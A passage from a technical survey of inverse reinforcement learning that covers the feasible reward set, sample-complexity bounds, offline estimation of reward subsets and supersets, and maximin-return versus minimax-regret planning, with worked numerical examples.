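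The first is a reward that depends only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to state s₊ with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to s₋, while the other action leads to each with probability one half. The expert's choice implies that s₊ is at least as good as s₋. If the learner estimates the probability of reaching s₊ under the expert's action as slightly below one half, it concludes the opposite. The true set contains the reward that gives 1 in s₊ and −1 in s₋, and the nearest reward in the estimated set gives 0 in both, so the distance is 1 however small the error. If rewards may also depend on the action, adding a small bonus for the expert's action brings the true reward into the estimated set.

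The second restriction is that the reward stays the same at every step. In the example, the expert takes different actions in the same state at the first and second steps, and only a small difference in where the actions lead can explain this. If the estimate reverses that difference, it also reverses which of two states must have the higher reward, and the estimated and true sets are at least 1/4 apart.

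The third requires every action the expert avoids to be worse by at least a fixed margin. If the margin is the largest that bounded rewards can produce under the true dynamics, a slight estimation error can leave no reward that meets it, so the estimated set is empty.

These restrictions are popular because they remove many implausible explanations. The examples show that they can also remove the small adjustments that compensate for estimation errors. Metelli and colleagues leave open which restrictions are safe in general.

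### How many samples any method needs

For rewards restricted only by their limits, the 2023 paper proves a lower bound on the number of samples. Any method that meets the requirement needs, in the worst case and ignoring constants, at least

(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples for S states and A actions. This holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps and H³ becomes H².

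The two terms in the bracket come from two kinds of hard environment. In the kind that gives the log(1/δ) term, every action in a certain state leads to s₊ or s₋ with equal probability, except that one action may lead to s₊ with probability ½ + ε′. The agent then stays in s₊ or s₋ until the end. If there is such an action, the expert avoids it.

Under a reward of −1 per step in s₊ and 1 per step in s₋, the special action loses 2ε′ for every remaining step, so the expert can avoid it even if its immediate reward is higher by 2ε′ times the number of remaining steps. If no action is special, the reward that includes this higher immediate reward is not feasible, and the nearest feasible reward differs from it by ε′ times the number of remaining steps. With ten steps left and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner has to detect an ε′ of about 0.01. That is like telling a fair coin from one that lands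 heads 51% of the time, which takes on the order of 10,000 tosses. In general, the test takes about H² log(1/δ)/ε² samples, and the learner has to run it for every action in every state at every step.

The S term comes from environments in which the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. For any such pattern, the feasible set contains rewards that are high in exactly the states that the alternative action makes less likely, so the learner has to recover most of the pattern. The number of sufficiently different patterns grows exponentially with S, so identifying one requires information proportional to S, and each sample provides very little.

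### Uniform sampling and a worked case

US-IRL (uniform-sampling IRL) is a simple algorithm that repeatedly takes one sample for every state, action and step, updates p̂, and calculates how far the estimated set could still be from the true one. It stops when that distance is at most ε. To calculate the distance, it multiplies the number of remaining steps by a confidence limit on the error in p̂, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. Metelli and colleagues prove that US-IRL matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so choosing samples more cleverly can't improve much on it in the worst case. It might still help in easier environments, which their analysis does not cover.

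With S = 100, A = 5, H = 20 and δ = 0.05, H³SA is 4 million and the bracket is about 103, of which S contributes 100 and log(1/δ) about 3. For a useful tolerance of ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ samples. This is 100 times the number for ε = 1, a tolerance that any estimate meets because two feasible sets are never more than 1 apart.

These figures show only how the formula scales. The lower bound assumes δ ≤ 1/32, and the proof of its S term assumes a horizon of at least 131. With the published constants, setting ε = 0.1 gives about 8 million samples for the lower bound and 4 × 10¹² for the guarantee on US-IRL. The two results agree on how the number of samples grows, but they leave a very wide range for the number a particular problem needs.

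The S term arises because the estimate must be accurate for every reward at once. For one fixed reward, the relevant error is Σ (p − p̂)V. Errors of opposite sign in p̂ partly cancel in this sum, and its size is about 1/√n after n samples if V is between −1 and 1. But the Hausdorff distance depends on the worst reward in the set, and some reward has a V that is positive wherever p̂ is too low and negative wherever it is too high, so the errors all add up. Suppose 100 next states are equally likely and the learner has taken 10,000 samples of one action. The error for a fixed V is typically about 0.01, whereas the errors without cancellation add up to about 0.08. Because the error shrinks as 1/√n, reducing 0.08 to 0.01 takes about 64 times as many samples.

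For comparison, Lazzati and colleagues cite an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning with one known reward. It estimates the best achievable return to within ε from about (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) episodes. Another algorithm, for *reward-free exploration*, handles any reward specified afterwards and needs about (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) episodes. Here ε is an error in the return, so ε = 1 is a meaningful tolerance on a scale from −20 to 20. In the worked case, one known reward takes about 1.2 × 10⁷ episodes and all rewards together take about 4 × 10⁸, or 34 times as many.

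The bound for the feasible set has the same form, but its ε is an error in individual rewards. Guaranteeing a loss in return of at most 1 through the Hausdorff distance requires ε = 1/(2H) = 0.025, which makes the bound on the number of samples 1,600 times as large as at ε = 1. It is unclear whether a learner needs this many samples when only returns matter, because Metelli and colleagues leave lower bounds in terms of returns to later work.

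### A weaker criterion, and learners that have to act

Earlier upper bounds lacked the extra factor of S because they used an easier criterion. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues fixed one reward in the true set and one in the estimated set in their 2021 paper, and asked only that each have a close counterpart in the other set. The learner then does not have to guard against a reward that exploits the errors in its estimates. As Metelli and colleagues restate the result, uniform sampling with a generative model needs on the order of

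γ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the error in the optimal action values. At γ = 0.9, with 100 states and 5 actions, this is about 4 × 10⁶/ε². The guarantee is adequate for a learner that will use one particular reward. It is too weak for a worst-case planner, which deliberately looks for the member of the set that does the most damage.

Most learners have no generative model either. A robot, for example, can't choose its starting state and has to reach other states by acting. *Active exploration for inverse reinforcement learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) introduced AceIRL for this setting. Metelli and colleagues give its sample complexity as about H⁵SA/ε², up to logarithmic factors, under the same kind of weaker criterion and with ε measured in returns. They also point out that the rewards it recovers may fall outside any limits fixed in advance.

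Having to act also changes what a learner can reasonably guarantee. If no policy reaches a state more than once in 10,000 episodes, estimating every reward there to within ε would take an enormous number of episodes, even though errors in that state hardly affect returns. Metelli and colleagues suggest weighting the difference between two rewards by how often a policy visits each state and action, and using the largest weighted difference over all policies as the distance. They say that their lower bound extends to learners that have to act with this distance, but leave open whether the feasible set still changes smoothly with the estimates.

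### Why large state spaces defeat the feasible set

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so the methods are impractical when the state is a camera image or a continuous position. Work on ordinary reinforcement learning often avoids this problem by assuming structure. In a *linear MDP*, d known features describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. The number of samples needed to find a good policy then depends on d instead of the number of states.

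*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that this structure is not enough for the feasible set. The proof in their 2025 paper uses a problem with one step, two actions and one feature, which is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Every linear reward therefore assigns some number θ between −1 and 1 to action 1 and 0 to action 2, and these values are the same in every state.

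If the expert takes action 1 everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes action 2 in just one state, the two actions must be equally good there, so θ must be 0. With a million states, a learner that has queried the expert in all but one cannot tell which set is correct, and the two sets are at distance 1, so it must query the expert in every state. Linear structure does not help because it constrains the environment and the reward but not the expert's policy. If the learner already knows that policy, about (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states.

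This extreme example shows a weakness in the definition of the set. One unusual choice, in one state out of a million, excludes every reward except zero, even though under θ = 1 that choice lowers the expert's return by only a millionth of a unit on average if all starting states are equally likely.

The problem is much easier if small mistakes are allowed. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) also prove that S queries are necessary when the expert is only known to lose between L and U, but their definition requires the learner to succeed at every tolerance, however small. If the expert may lose up to 0.1, the two sets in the million-state example run from −0.1 to 1 and from −0.1000001 to 1, a difference no practical learner would need to detect.

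Lazzati and colleagues also object that no algorithm can output a set with infinitely many members. This matters less in small environments, where a finite list of linear constraints describes the whole set and a planner can work with them directly. In large environments, the list becomes unmanageable.

### Replacing membership with a score

*Reward compatibility*, which Lazzati and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended in 2025, replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. The score of a reward r is the amount the expert loses under it:

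best achievable return under r − return of the expert's policy under r.

The feasible rewards are exactly those with a score of zero. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a score of 0.01. Lowering the muffin's reward to 0 raises the score to 1. Neither reward is feasible, but the first better describes someone who chose the muffin. For an expert known to lose between L and U, the score is the distance from that range to the expert's loss under the candidate reward.

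The learner no longer tries to produce a set. It receives one reward at a time and accepts it if the estimated score is below a threshold. CATY-IRL, the algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues propose, works in two stages:

1. It explores the environment with a reward-free method, so that it can later estimate the best achievable return under any reward.
2. Given a reward, it estimates that best return, estimates the expert's return by averaging the reward over the recorded demonstrations, and subtracts the second from the first.

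The expert's return is an average over whole trajectories, so rare choices barely change it, and the learner does not need to know what the expert does in every state. In a linear MDP, CATY-IRL requires about (H³d/ε²) log(1/δ) expert trajectories and (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) episodes of exploration to estimate every score to within ε. With d = 10, H = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 4 × 10⁸ episodes of exploration, regardless of the number of states.

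In small environments, exploration takes about (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Using the score therefore doesn't remove the S term when the learner must be ready for any reward. The same construction shows that reward-free exploration takes equally many episodes in the worst case, which raises the previous lower bound for that problem by a factor of H.

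If the learner has only a few candidate rewards to check, it can explore separately for each one. This needs less data as long as the number of candidates N satisfies N log(N/δ) ≤ S + log(1/δ), which holds for up to 17 candidates in the worked case. Checking a single reward takes about 1.2 × 10⁷ episodes and roughly 1,200 expert trajectories, again ignoring constants.

A reward whose true score is within ε of the threshold may end up on the wrong side of it, so the learner has to choose which kind of error to allow. If it sets the threshold at Δ + ε, it will accept every reward with a true score up to Δ, along with some whose true scores are as high as Δ + 2ε. A worst-case planner would normally choose this option, because leaving out the true reward is more dangerous than including a few others.

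Accepting more rewards makes the planner somewhat more cautious. In the two-exit example, a threshold of 1 relaxes the inequality to x₁ + 9l ≥ x₂ + 9r − 1. After the exits swap, action 1's possible advantage over action 2 then ranges from −20 to 5, instead of −20 to 4.

The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the second muffin reward by 100 leaves its optimal policy unchanged but lowers its score from 1 to 0.01, the same score as the much more plausible first reward. Any reward can pass any threshold above zero if it is scaled down enough, even a reward for the opposite of what the expert wants. A threshold therefore has a clear meaning only if the learner also fixes the scale, for example by requiring the best and worst policies to differ in value by a set amount.

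A worst-case planner needs to find the worst reward, and testing rewards one at a time does not find it. The best achievable return is a maximum of functions that are linear in the reward, and the expert's return is also linear, so the accepted rewards form a convex set, which helps the search. The search still depends on good estimates of the best achievable return, which the learner gets by exploring. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of recorded trajectories, without exploration, can leave the score undetermined.

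## Estimating the set from a fixed dataset

The learner often can't explore the environment or question the expert. Lazzati and colleagues note in *Reward Compatibility* that a trial run could damage a helicopter or hurt people on the road. The learner then has to work *offline*, with one batch of the expert's trajectories and perhaps a second batch from another policy, and it can't collect more.

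Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study this setting for an expert that always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. They use the expert's trajectories to learn which states it visits and what it does there, and the second batch to estimate the dynamics. They assume that wherever the expert goes, the policy that collected the second batch takes the expert's action at least some of the time. This holds automatically if the second batch also comes from the expert.

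### Identical data, different feasible sets

Suppose that in the two-exit example the recordings contain only an expert taking action 1 and ending up in L. The learner knows that each action leads to one of the exits and that both exits are absorbing, but nobody has ever tried action 2. It might lead to R, or it might lead to L as well. The recordings would be the same in both cases, but the feasible rewards would differ:

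- If action 2 leads to R, the feasible rewards satisfy x₁ + 9l ≥ x₂ + 9r, as before.
- If action 2 leads to L, the exits make no difference to the choice, and the feasible rewards satisfy x₁ ≥ x₂.

The reward with x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, l = 1 and r = −1 is in the first set. It enters the second set only if x₁ or x₂ changes by at least 1. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is therefore 1, the largest possible value when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Any estimate is at least 0.5 from one of the two sets, however many trajectories the learner has.

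Lazzati and colleagues prove this in general, even for a learner that already knows the expert's policy in every state. They take an action missing from the data and construct two environments that differ only in where that action leads. The two feasible sets differ, so they are some fixed distance c apart. The data have the same distribution in both environments, so any method's estimates do too. To succeed in both environments, a method would have to come within c/2 of each set more than half the time, which is impossible because no estimate can be within c/2 of both.

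The proof works for any reasonable distance between sets, so choosing a different distance does not help. But it requires that some policy can reach the part of the environment that is missing from the data. If no policy can, the missing dynamics affect no policy's return, and the feasible set remains learnable.

### A subset and a superset

Since the data can't determine the feasible set, Lazzati and colleagues replace it with two sets that the data can determine. They consider all the dynamics that match the true ones wherever the recorded policies go and are arbitrary elsewhere, each with its own feasible set.

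- The *learnable subset* is the intersection of these sets. A reward in it makes the expert optimal whatever the missing actions do.
- The *learnable superset* is their union. A reward outside it does not make the expert optimal under any dynamics consistent with the data.

The true dynamics are among those considered, so the true feasible set lies between the other two sets. If the data cover every state and action, all three sets are the same.

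In the two-exit example, let q be the unknown probability that action 2 leads to R. The expert is optimal if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 9q(r − l). This condition is linear in q, so checking q = 0 and q = 1 is enough. The subset contains the rewards that satisfy the condition for both values, and the superset contains those that satisfy it for at least one.

| x₁, x₂, l, r | What the expert wants | Feasible if action 2 leads to R | Feasible if action 2 leads to L | Position |
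|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | To take action 1 | Yes | Yes | In the subset |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | To be in L | Yes | Yes | In the subset |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | To be in L and out of R, though action 1 is unpleasant | Yes | No | Only in the superset |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | To be in R | No | Yes | Only in the superset |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | To take action 2 | No | No | In neither |

These two sets are the tightest that any method can reliably learn. A larger subset would include some reward that is infeasible under dynamics consistent with the data. If those were the true dynamics, the data would look the same and the method would still include that reward, so its output would not be a subset of the feasible set. Similarly, a smaller superset would leave out a reward that is feasible under some consistent dynamics.

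Both sets require the expert to be optimal only from its starting point. The older definition requires optimality in every state, so the learner would also have to allow for every possible expert action in the states it has no data on. A reward in the subset would then have to make all actions in those states equally good, whichever states they lead to. If at least one state is missing at every step, only nearly constant rewards meet this condition. From the second step on, these rewards are the same for all the expert's actions at a given step and no higher for any other action.

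### The limits of expert data

Even under the newer definition, the subset is restrictive if the data come only from the expert. Every reward function in it must give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state, because an untried action might lead to exactly the same next states, and then only the immediate rewards could explain the expert's choice. In the two-exit example, this condition is x₁ ≥ x₂.

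The subset therefore excludes every reward under which the expert accepts something unpleasant for a later benefit. Paying for a train ticket or getting vaccinated would have to be at least as rewarding in itself as the alternatives. Lazzati and colleagues call this "a bitter lesson" and say it brings IRL close to behavioural cloning. The limitation is serious because explaining such sacrifices is one of the main reasons to infer a reward. It disappears once the learner knows where an alternative action leads, if that action leads to different next states than the expert's does. The subset then includes some rewards that give the alternative a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

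### Two algorithms

IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) is the simpler of the two algorithms that Lazzati and colleagues propose. It records the states the expert visits and the actions the expert takes there. It estimates the dynamics of each recorded action from the frequencies of the next states and treats these estimates as exact. It assumes that any unrecorded action could lead to any state, then forms the intersection and the union of the resulting feasible reward sets.

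IRLO can test a candidate reward without writing out either set. It works backwards from the last step, computing the highest and lowest value each action could have under the permitted dynamics. This takes time proportional to HS²A.

To measure accuracy, Lazzati and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance with a new distance between rewards. At each step it takes the average difference over recorded states and actions, weighted by how often the second policy visits them, and adds the largest difference anywhere else. It sums these over the steps and divides by the largest reward, so rewards no longer need fixed limits. Up to logarithmic factors, IRLO needs at most

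(H³Z log(1/δ)/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S) + log(1/δ)/ρ

trajectories in the second batch. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the second policy can visit, which is at most SAH, and ρ is the probability of the rarest one. (The last term is a close approximation when ρ is small.) With 100 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 20, full coverage and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 6 × 10⁹ trajectories for ε = 2, which corresponds to a difference of 0.1 per step.

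The number of expert trajectories needed does not depend on ε, because one observation is enough to learn what the expert does in a state. If the expert visits each of 100 states in 1% of runs at each of 20 steps, about 1,200 trajectories will almost certainly include every state at every step.

With finite data, however, IRLO's estimates of the dynamics are slightly wrong, and so are the boundaries of its two sets. A feasible reward close to the boundary may fall outside the estimated superset. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, prevents this by using a *confidence set* of dynamics. For each recorded action, this set includes all next-state probabilities whose total difference from the observed frequencies is below a limit that shrinks with more observations. The confidence set contains the true dynamics with high probability. PIRLO takes the intersection and the union over the whole confidence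 set, so its subset is smaller than IRLO's and its superset is larger. If the confidence set contains the true dynamics and the recorded trajectories cover the states the expert visits, the true feasible set lies between PIRLO's subset and superset, even when the estimates are rough.

Computing these sets exactly is hard, because the same dynamics must apply to both the expert's action and the alternative. PIRLO drops that requirement:

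- A reward enters the subset if the expert's action under its least favourable dynamics is at least as good as every alternative under its most favourable dynamics.
- A reward enters the superset if the expert's action under its most favourable dynamics is at least as good as every alternative under its least favourable dynamics.

This shrinks the subset and enlarges the superset a little more, so the true set still lies between them. The test takes only slightly longer than IRLO's.

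The guarantee requires more data. PIRLO's bound has an extra term of order

(H⁶ log(1/δ)/(ρ_Eε²)) · (log(1/δ) + S),

where ρ_E is the smallest probability with which the second policy visits any state and action on the expert's path. If the second policy visits all 500 pairs of state and action equally often, this term comes to about 2.5 × 10¹² trajectories, 400 times as many as IRLO needs. These are upper bounds, and Lazzati and colleagues prove no lower bounds, so it is unclear how much of the difference is unavoidable. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to treat rarely visited actions as if they were missing. The sets are then looser, but the learner no longer needs accurate estimates for the rarest actions.

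PIRLO can also check a reward from another algorithm. With high confidence, a reward in its subset is feasible and one outside its superset is not. The data are insufficient to classify a reward that is in the superset but not the subset. Lazzati and colleagues demonstrated this on recorded highway driving with a few easily interpreted rewards.

Missing data also leave reward-compatibility scores undetermined. If the expert only wants to be in R, the expert's loss is 9 if action 2 leads to R and 0 if it leads to L. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) therefore define scores that allow for the unknown dynamics. Their offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, needs about (H⁴ log(1/δ)/(ρε²))(S + log(1/δ)) trajectories to estimate the dynamics, whether or not the expert is optimal. It works only in small environments, because its notion of coverage does not apply to linear MDPs.

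### Learning a map from values to rewards

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) instead treat the formula that generates the feasible rewards as a function, the *reward mapping*, which takes values V and deviation costs c and returns a reward. The costs affect the reward only for actions the expert never takes. If V and c range up to the number of remaining steps, the mapping produces every feasible reward between −1 and 1, along with some larger ones.

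The learner estimates this function instead of a set, so Zhao and colleagues can compare the true and estimated rewards for the same V and c. The Hausdorff distance instead pairs each reward with its nearest neighbour. They prove that for any given distance between rewards, their criterion is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance. They measure the distance between two rewards by how much the value of one chosen *evaluation policy* differs under them, averaged over the states that policy visits. The approach avoids the impossibility result because the learner can succeed even if its data don't cover parts of the environment that this policy doesn't visit.

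The RLP (Reward Learning with Pessimism) algorithm uses trajectories that record both the expert's action and the action actually taken. It puts the estimated dynamics and expert actions into the formula, then subtracts a penalty from each reward. The penalty is small for actions with many observations and of order H for actions with none. It is large enough that, with high probability, every estimated reward r̂ is at most the corresponding true reward r.

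Suppose the evaluation policy is the expert, which is optimal under every feasible reward. Let π be an optimal policy under r̂. Then, in the original environment,

return of π under r ≥ return of π under r̂ ≥ return of the expert under r̂ ≥ return of the expert under r − ε.

The first step holds because r̂ never exceeds r, the second because π is optimal under r̂, and the third because the two rewards give the expert similar values. So π loses at most ε. Without the penalty, the first step could fail because π might choose an action whose reward the learner had overestimated.

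The amount of data depends on how well the recorded policy covers the evaluation policy. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient* C\*, which has to satisfy

(1/(HS)) Σ d_eval(s,a)/d_data(s,a) ≤ C\*.

The sum runs over all states, actions and steps, and the two d's are the probabilities that the evaluation policy and the recorded policy visit each combination. If both are the same deterministic policy, every ratio is at most 1, so C\* = 1 is enough. In the two-exit example, suppose the recorded policy takes action 2 in 10% of runs and the evaluation policy always takes it. The ratio is then 10 for one of the three states at each step and 0 for the other two, which gives C\* = 10/3. If the recorded policy never takes action 2, C\* is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

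For small ε, RLP needs about H⁴SC\* log N/ε² trajectories, where log N measures the variety of values V that the learner must handle. For the full range of V, log N is about S, so the bound becomes H⁴S²C\*/ε², as Lazzati and colleagues report. If the evaluation policy is the expert and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound shrinks by a factor of H. For 100 states, a horizon of 20, expert data and ε = 1, this smaller bound is about 8 × 10⁷ trajectories, again ignoring constants.

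Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of H²SC\* min(S,A)/ε². It has the same dependence on S as the general upper bound when there are at least as many actions as states, but differs by a factor of H². They conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting, because apart from log N the upper bound resembles the bound for finding a good policy offline with a known reward. This conclusion is fair for a few candidate values V, but for the full range log N adds a factor of about S.

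Lazzati and colleagues object that this approach tries to estimate the older feasible set, which incomplete data can't determine, and that its rewards make the expert only approximately optimal. A reward that makes the expert exactly optimal is easy to find, since assigning 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others always works.

A more important limitation for transfer is that the guarantee applies to the original environment, where copying the expert would also work. Zhao and colleagues extend it to new environments that are sufficiently similar, using coefficients much like C\*. Without that similarity, the penalised rewards still give a valid lower bound on any policy's return, because they never exceed the true rewards. But they can understate how much return a policy loses compared with the best one. Suppose both actions lead to L in the new environment, and the true reward is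 the one that makes action 1 unpleasant (−1, 1, 1, −1). Action 2 is then better by 2. A penalty of about 10 for having no data on action 2 would make action 1 look better under every estimated reward, so the planner would calculate no loss from choosing action 1.

### Which set a cautious planner should use

To guard against every reward the expert might have, a planner should use the superset, because only it is sure to contain the true reward. The subset is useful for other purposes, such as picking a single reward that certainly explains the demonstrations.

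Using the subset can go wrong in the new environment, where the exits are swapped so that action 1 leads to R and action 2 leads to L. Suppose again that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the old data contain only action 1. The value of action 1 minus that of action 2 is (x₁ − x₂) − 9(l − r), which ranges from −18 to 4 over the subset. A planner that uses the subset therefore chooses action 2 and calculates that it will lose at most 4.

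But action 2 may have led to L in the old environment too. An expert who wanted to be in R and preferred action 1 (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, l = −1, r = 1) would then have behaved exactly as recorded, because neither action led to R. Under this reward, action 1 is better by 20 in the new environment, so the planner loses five times the maximum loss computed over the subset. The subset excludes this reward because the reward would not explain the expert's behaviour if action 2 had led to R. A cautious planner has reason to keep a reward that might be feasible, but the subset leaves out rewards whose feasibility is uncertain.

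The superset avoids this mistake but can be very uninformative. Over the superset, the difference ranges from −20 to 20, the same as with no demonstrations. If the learner knew that action 2 had led to R, the range would be −20 to 4, and action 2 would be the safer choice.

A little data on the missing action is enough to recover most of this information. Suppose the second batch includes 29 attempts at action 2, all leading to R. The learner can then be 95% confident that action 2 leads to R at least 90% of the time, because if the true rate were lower, 29 out of 29 would happen less than 5% of the time. (PIRLO would need more attempts, because its confidence limits have to hold for all states and actions at once.) With q between 0.9 and 1, the range over the superset is −20 to about 4.2, almost the same as with perfect knowledge. A million more recordings of the expert taking action 1 would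 leave the range at −20 to 20.

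## Two worst-case criteria: guaranteed return and maximum regret

A planner with a set of possible rewards still needs a rule for choosing one policy. A worst-case rule judges each policy by its worst result across that set. The result can be the return or the shortfall from the best possible return under the same reward, and these two measures often lead to different policies.

Let R be the set of rewards the planner guards against. It contains the rewards that are feasible under the old dynamics p and lie within a *bounding set*, such as all rewards between −1 and 1. Let J(π,r) be the return of policy π under reward r in the new environment, with dynamics p′. The *maximin return* criterion picks the policy that attains

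max over π of min over r in R of J(π,r).

The *regret* of π under r is the return of the best policy under r minus the return of π. The *minimax regret* criterion picks the policy that attains

min over π of max over r in R of [ max over π′ of J(π′,r) − J(π,r) ].

The old dynamics determine which rewards are in R, and the new dynamics determine the returns. If the new task has extra constraints, such as a fuel limit, π and π′ range only over policies that satisfy them.

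*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied maximin return to expert demonstrations. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposed a general worst-case approach that amounts to minimax regret when the task is planning in a new environment.

Both criteria describe a game in which the planner picks a policy and an adversary then picks one reward from R for the whole problem. The adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not how the random choices will turn out, so the planner can gain by randomising. Huang and colleagues contrast this with inverse reward design, which infers the true reward from a designer's imperfect one. That method takes the worst case separately for each step or trajectory, which they suspect is too pessimistic.

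### The two-route case

Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes and two candidate rewards, w₁ and w₂. The expert takes the top route, and the learner knows that the expert's return is within 25 of the best possible.

| Route | Return under w₁ | Return under w₂ | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

The top route is best under w₁ and 20 below the best under w₂, so both rewards fit the demonstration, as does every weighted average of them. Including the averages doesn't change the last two columns, because the lowest return and the largest regret always occur at w₁ or w₂.

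If the planner has to commit to one route, the bottom one is best under both criteria. If it can randomise, the best choice depends on the criterion. When it takes the top route with probability q, its expected return is 90 + 10q under w₁ and 90 − 20q under w₂. The lower of these is 90 − 20q, which is highest at q = 0, so under maximin return the planner never takes the top route. The expected regret is 10(1 − q) under w₁ and 20q under w₂. The larger of these is minimised when the two are equal, at q = 1/3, so under minimax regret the planner takes the top route a third of the time and has an expected regret of at most about 6.7.

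The expert's skill also affects the two criteria differently. If the learner knows that the expert is within ε of optimal, where ε is at most 20, the top route can be worse than the bottom one by at most ε. Maximin return still selects the bottom route for any ε above zero. Minimax regret selects the top route with probability 10/(10 + ε), which is 2/3 for ε = 5 and approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. If the expert is exactly optimal, both routes guarantee 90, so maximin return ranks them equally, even though the top route is never worse and may be better by 10.

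Minimax regret, unlike maximin return, tends to stay close to a good expert's policy. An optimal expert has zero regret in its own environment under every feasible reward, and an expert within ε of optimal has regret of at most ε. The criterion therefore departs from the demonstrated policy only if the expert may have made mistakes or the environment has changed.

Unlike regret, maximin return also depends on the overall level of returns. Suppose each route takes five steps, and we lower the reward under w₁ by 10 at every step. The top route now earns 50 under w₁ and the bottom route 40. The top route is still better by 10, so the demonstration fits as well as before and no regret changes. But the lowest return is now 50 for the top route and 40 for the bottom one, so maximin return switches to the top route. The selected route therefore depends on whether returns are generally higher under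 w₁ or w₂, and we can't infer that from the expert's choice between routes.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, familiar from decision theory, which is that adding an option the planner never uses can change its choice. Suppose the original numbers hold, but the new environment also has a third route that earns 120 under w₁ and nothing under w₂. The top route now has a regret of 20 under both rewards. The bottom route has a regret of 30 under w₁, and the new route has a regret of 90 under w₂. Under minimax regret, the planner now takes the top route every time instead of a third of the time. Under maximin return, it still takes the bottom route.

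### Earlier versions of the criteria

Huang and colleagues devised the two-route case to distinguish their criterion from *apprenticeship learning*, in which a learner tries to do at least as well as the expert without knowing the reward. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated this as a game. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. In the notation above, such a learner looks for

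min over π of max over r of [ J(π_E,r) − J(π,r) ],

where π_E is the expert's policy and both returns refer to the same environment. In the two-route case this criterion picks the top route, because the bottom one falls 10 short of the expert under w₁.

Maximin return compares a policy's return with zero, apprenticeship learning compares it with the expert's return, and minimax regret compares it with the best possible return. Comparing with the expert removes the problem of overall levels, because lowering all returns under one reward by the same amount lowers the expert's return too. Syed and Schapire point out that their apprenticeship learning method may also produce a policy substantially better than the expert's. This happens when some other policy has a higher return than the expert's for every choice of weights.

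But the expert's return is a poor benchmark after the dynamics change. The demonstrations were recorded under p, so they don't show what the expert would do under p′. In the swapped two-exit example, an expert who wanted to be in L would end up in R by repeating action 1. Huang and colleagues note that, as far as they know, apprenticeship learning requires the same environment for training and use.

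Minimax regret was proposed long before it was applied to demonstrations. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), by Regan and Boutilier, traces it to Savage, who suggested the criterion without endorsing it. Researchers later used it to make decisions for people whose preferences they only partly knew. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes a setting in which a system asks a user questions, obtains bounds on how much the user values each outcome, and recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret over all preferences within those bounds.

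*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) credits Xu and Mannor (2009) and Regan and Boutilier (2009) with bringing the criterion to MDPs with uncertain rewards. Regan and Boutilier's definition is the one given above, and they already used the phrase "feasible reward set". Their set came from an incomplete specification of the reward, whereas in IRL it comes from an expert's behaviour, but the criterion does not depend on the set's source.

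*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) extends the idea to problems where both the costs and the dynamics are uncertain. It presents minimax regret as a way to obtain robust policies that are not overly conservative.

### When every policy has the same guarantee

Maximin return depends on the overall level of rewards, so it can't rank policies in one common setting. Suppose the process never ends, future rewards are discounted by a factor γ, and the bounding set allows every reward between −1 and 1. Constant rewards fit any optimal expert, so R contains the reward that is −1 everywhere. Under that reward, every policy earns −1/(1 − γ) in every environment, or −10 at γ = 0.9. No reward within the limits can give any policy less, so this is the worst-case return of every policy.

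More demonstrations would not help, because the constant reward fits all of them. Excluding constant rewards would not help either, because a reward of −0.999 for the expert's actions and −1 for everything else still gives every policy a return between −10 and −9.99. Setting the reward limits to 0 and 1 instead would only change the guaranteed return from −10 to 0.

A noisy expert does rule out constant rewards, unless it chooses uniformly at random, but the improvement can be small. Suppose the expert's frequencies in the two-exit example show that action 1 was better by exactly 1. After the exits swap, either action alone can still earn −10. Tossing a coin between them guarantees −9.5, so it is the maximin-return choice.

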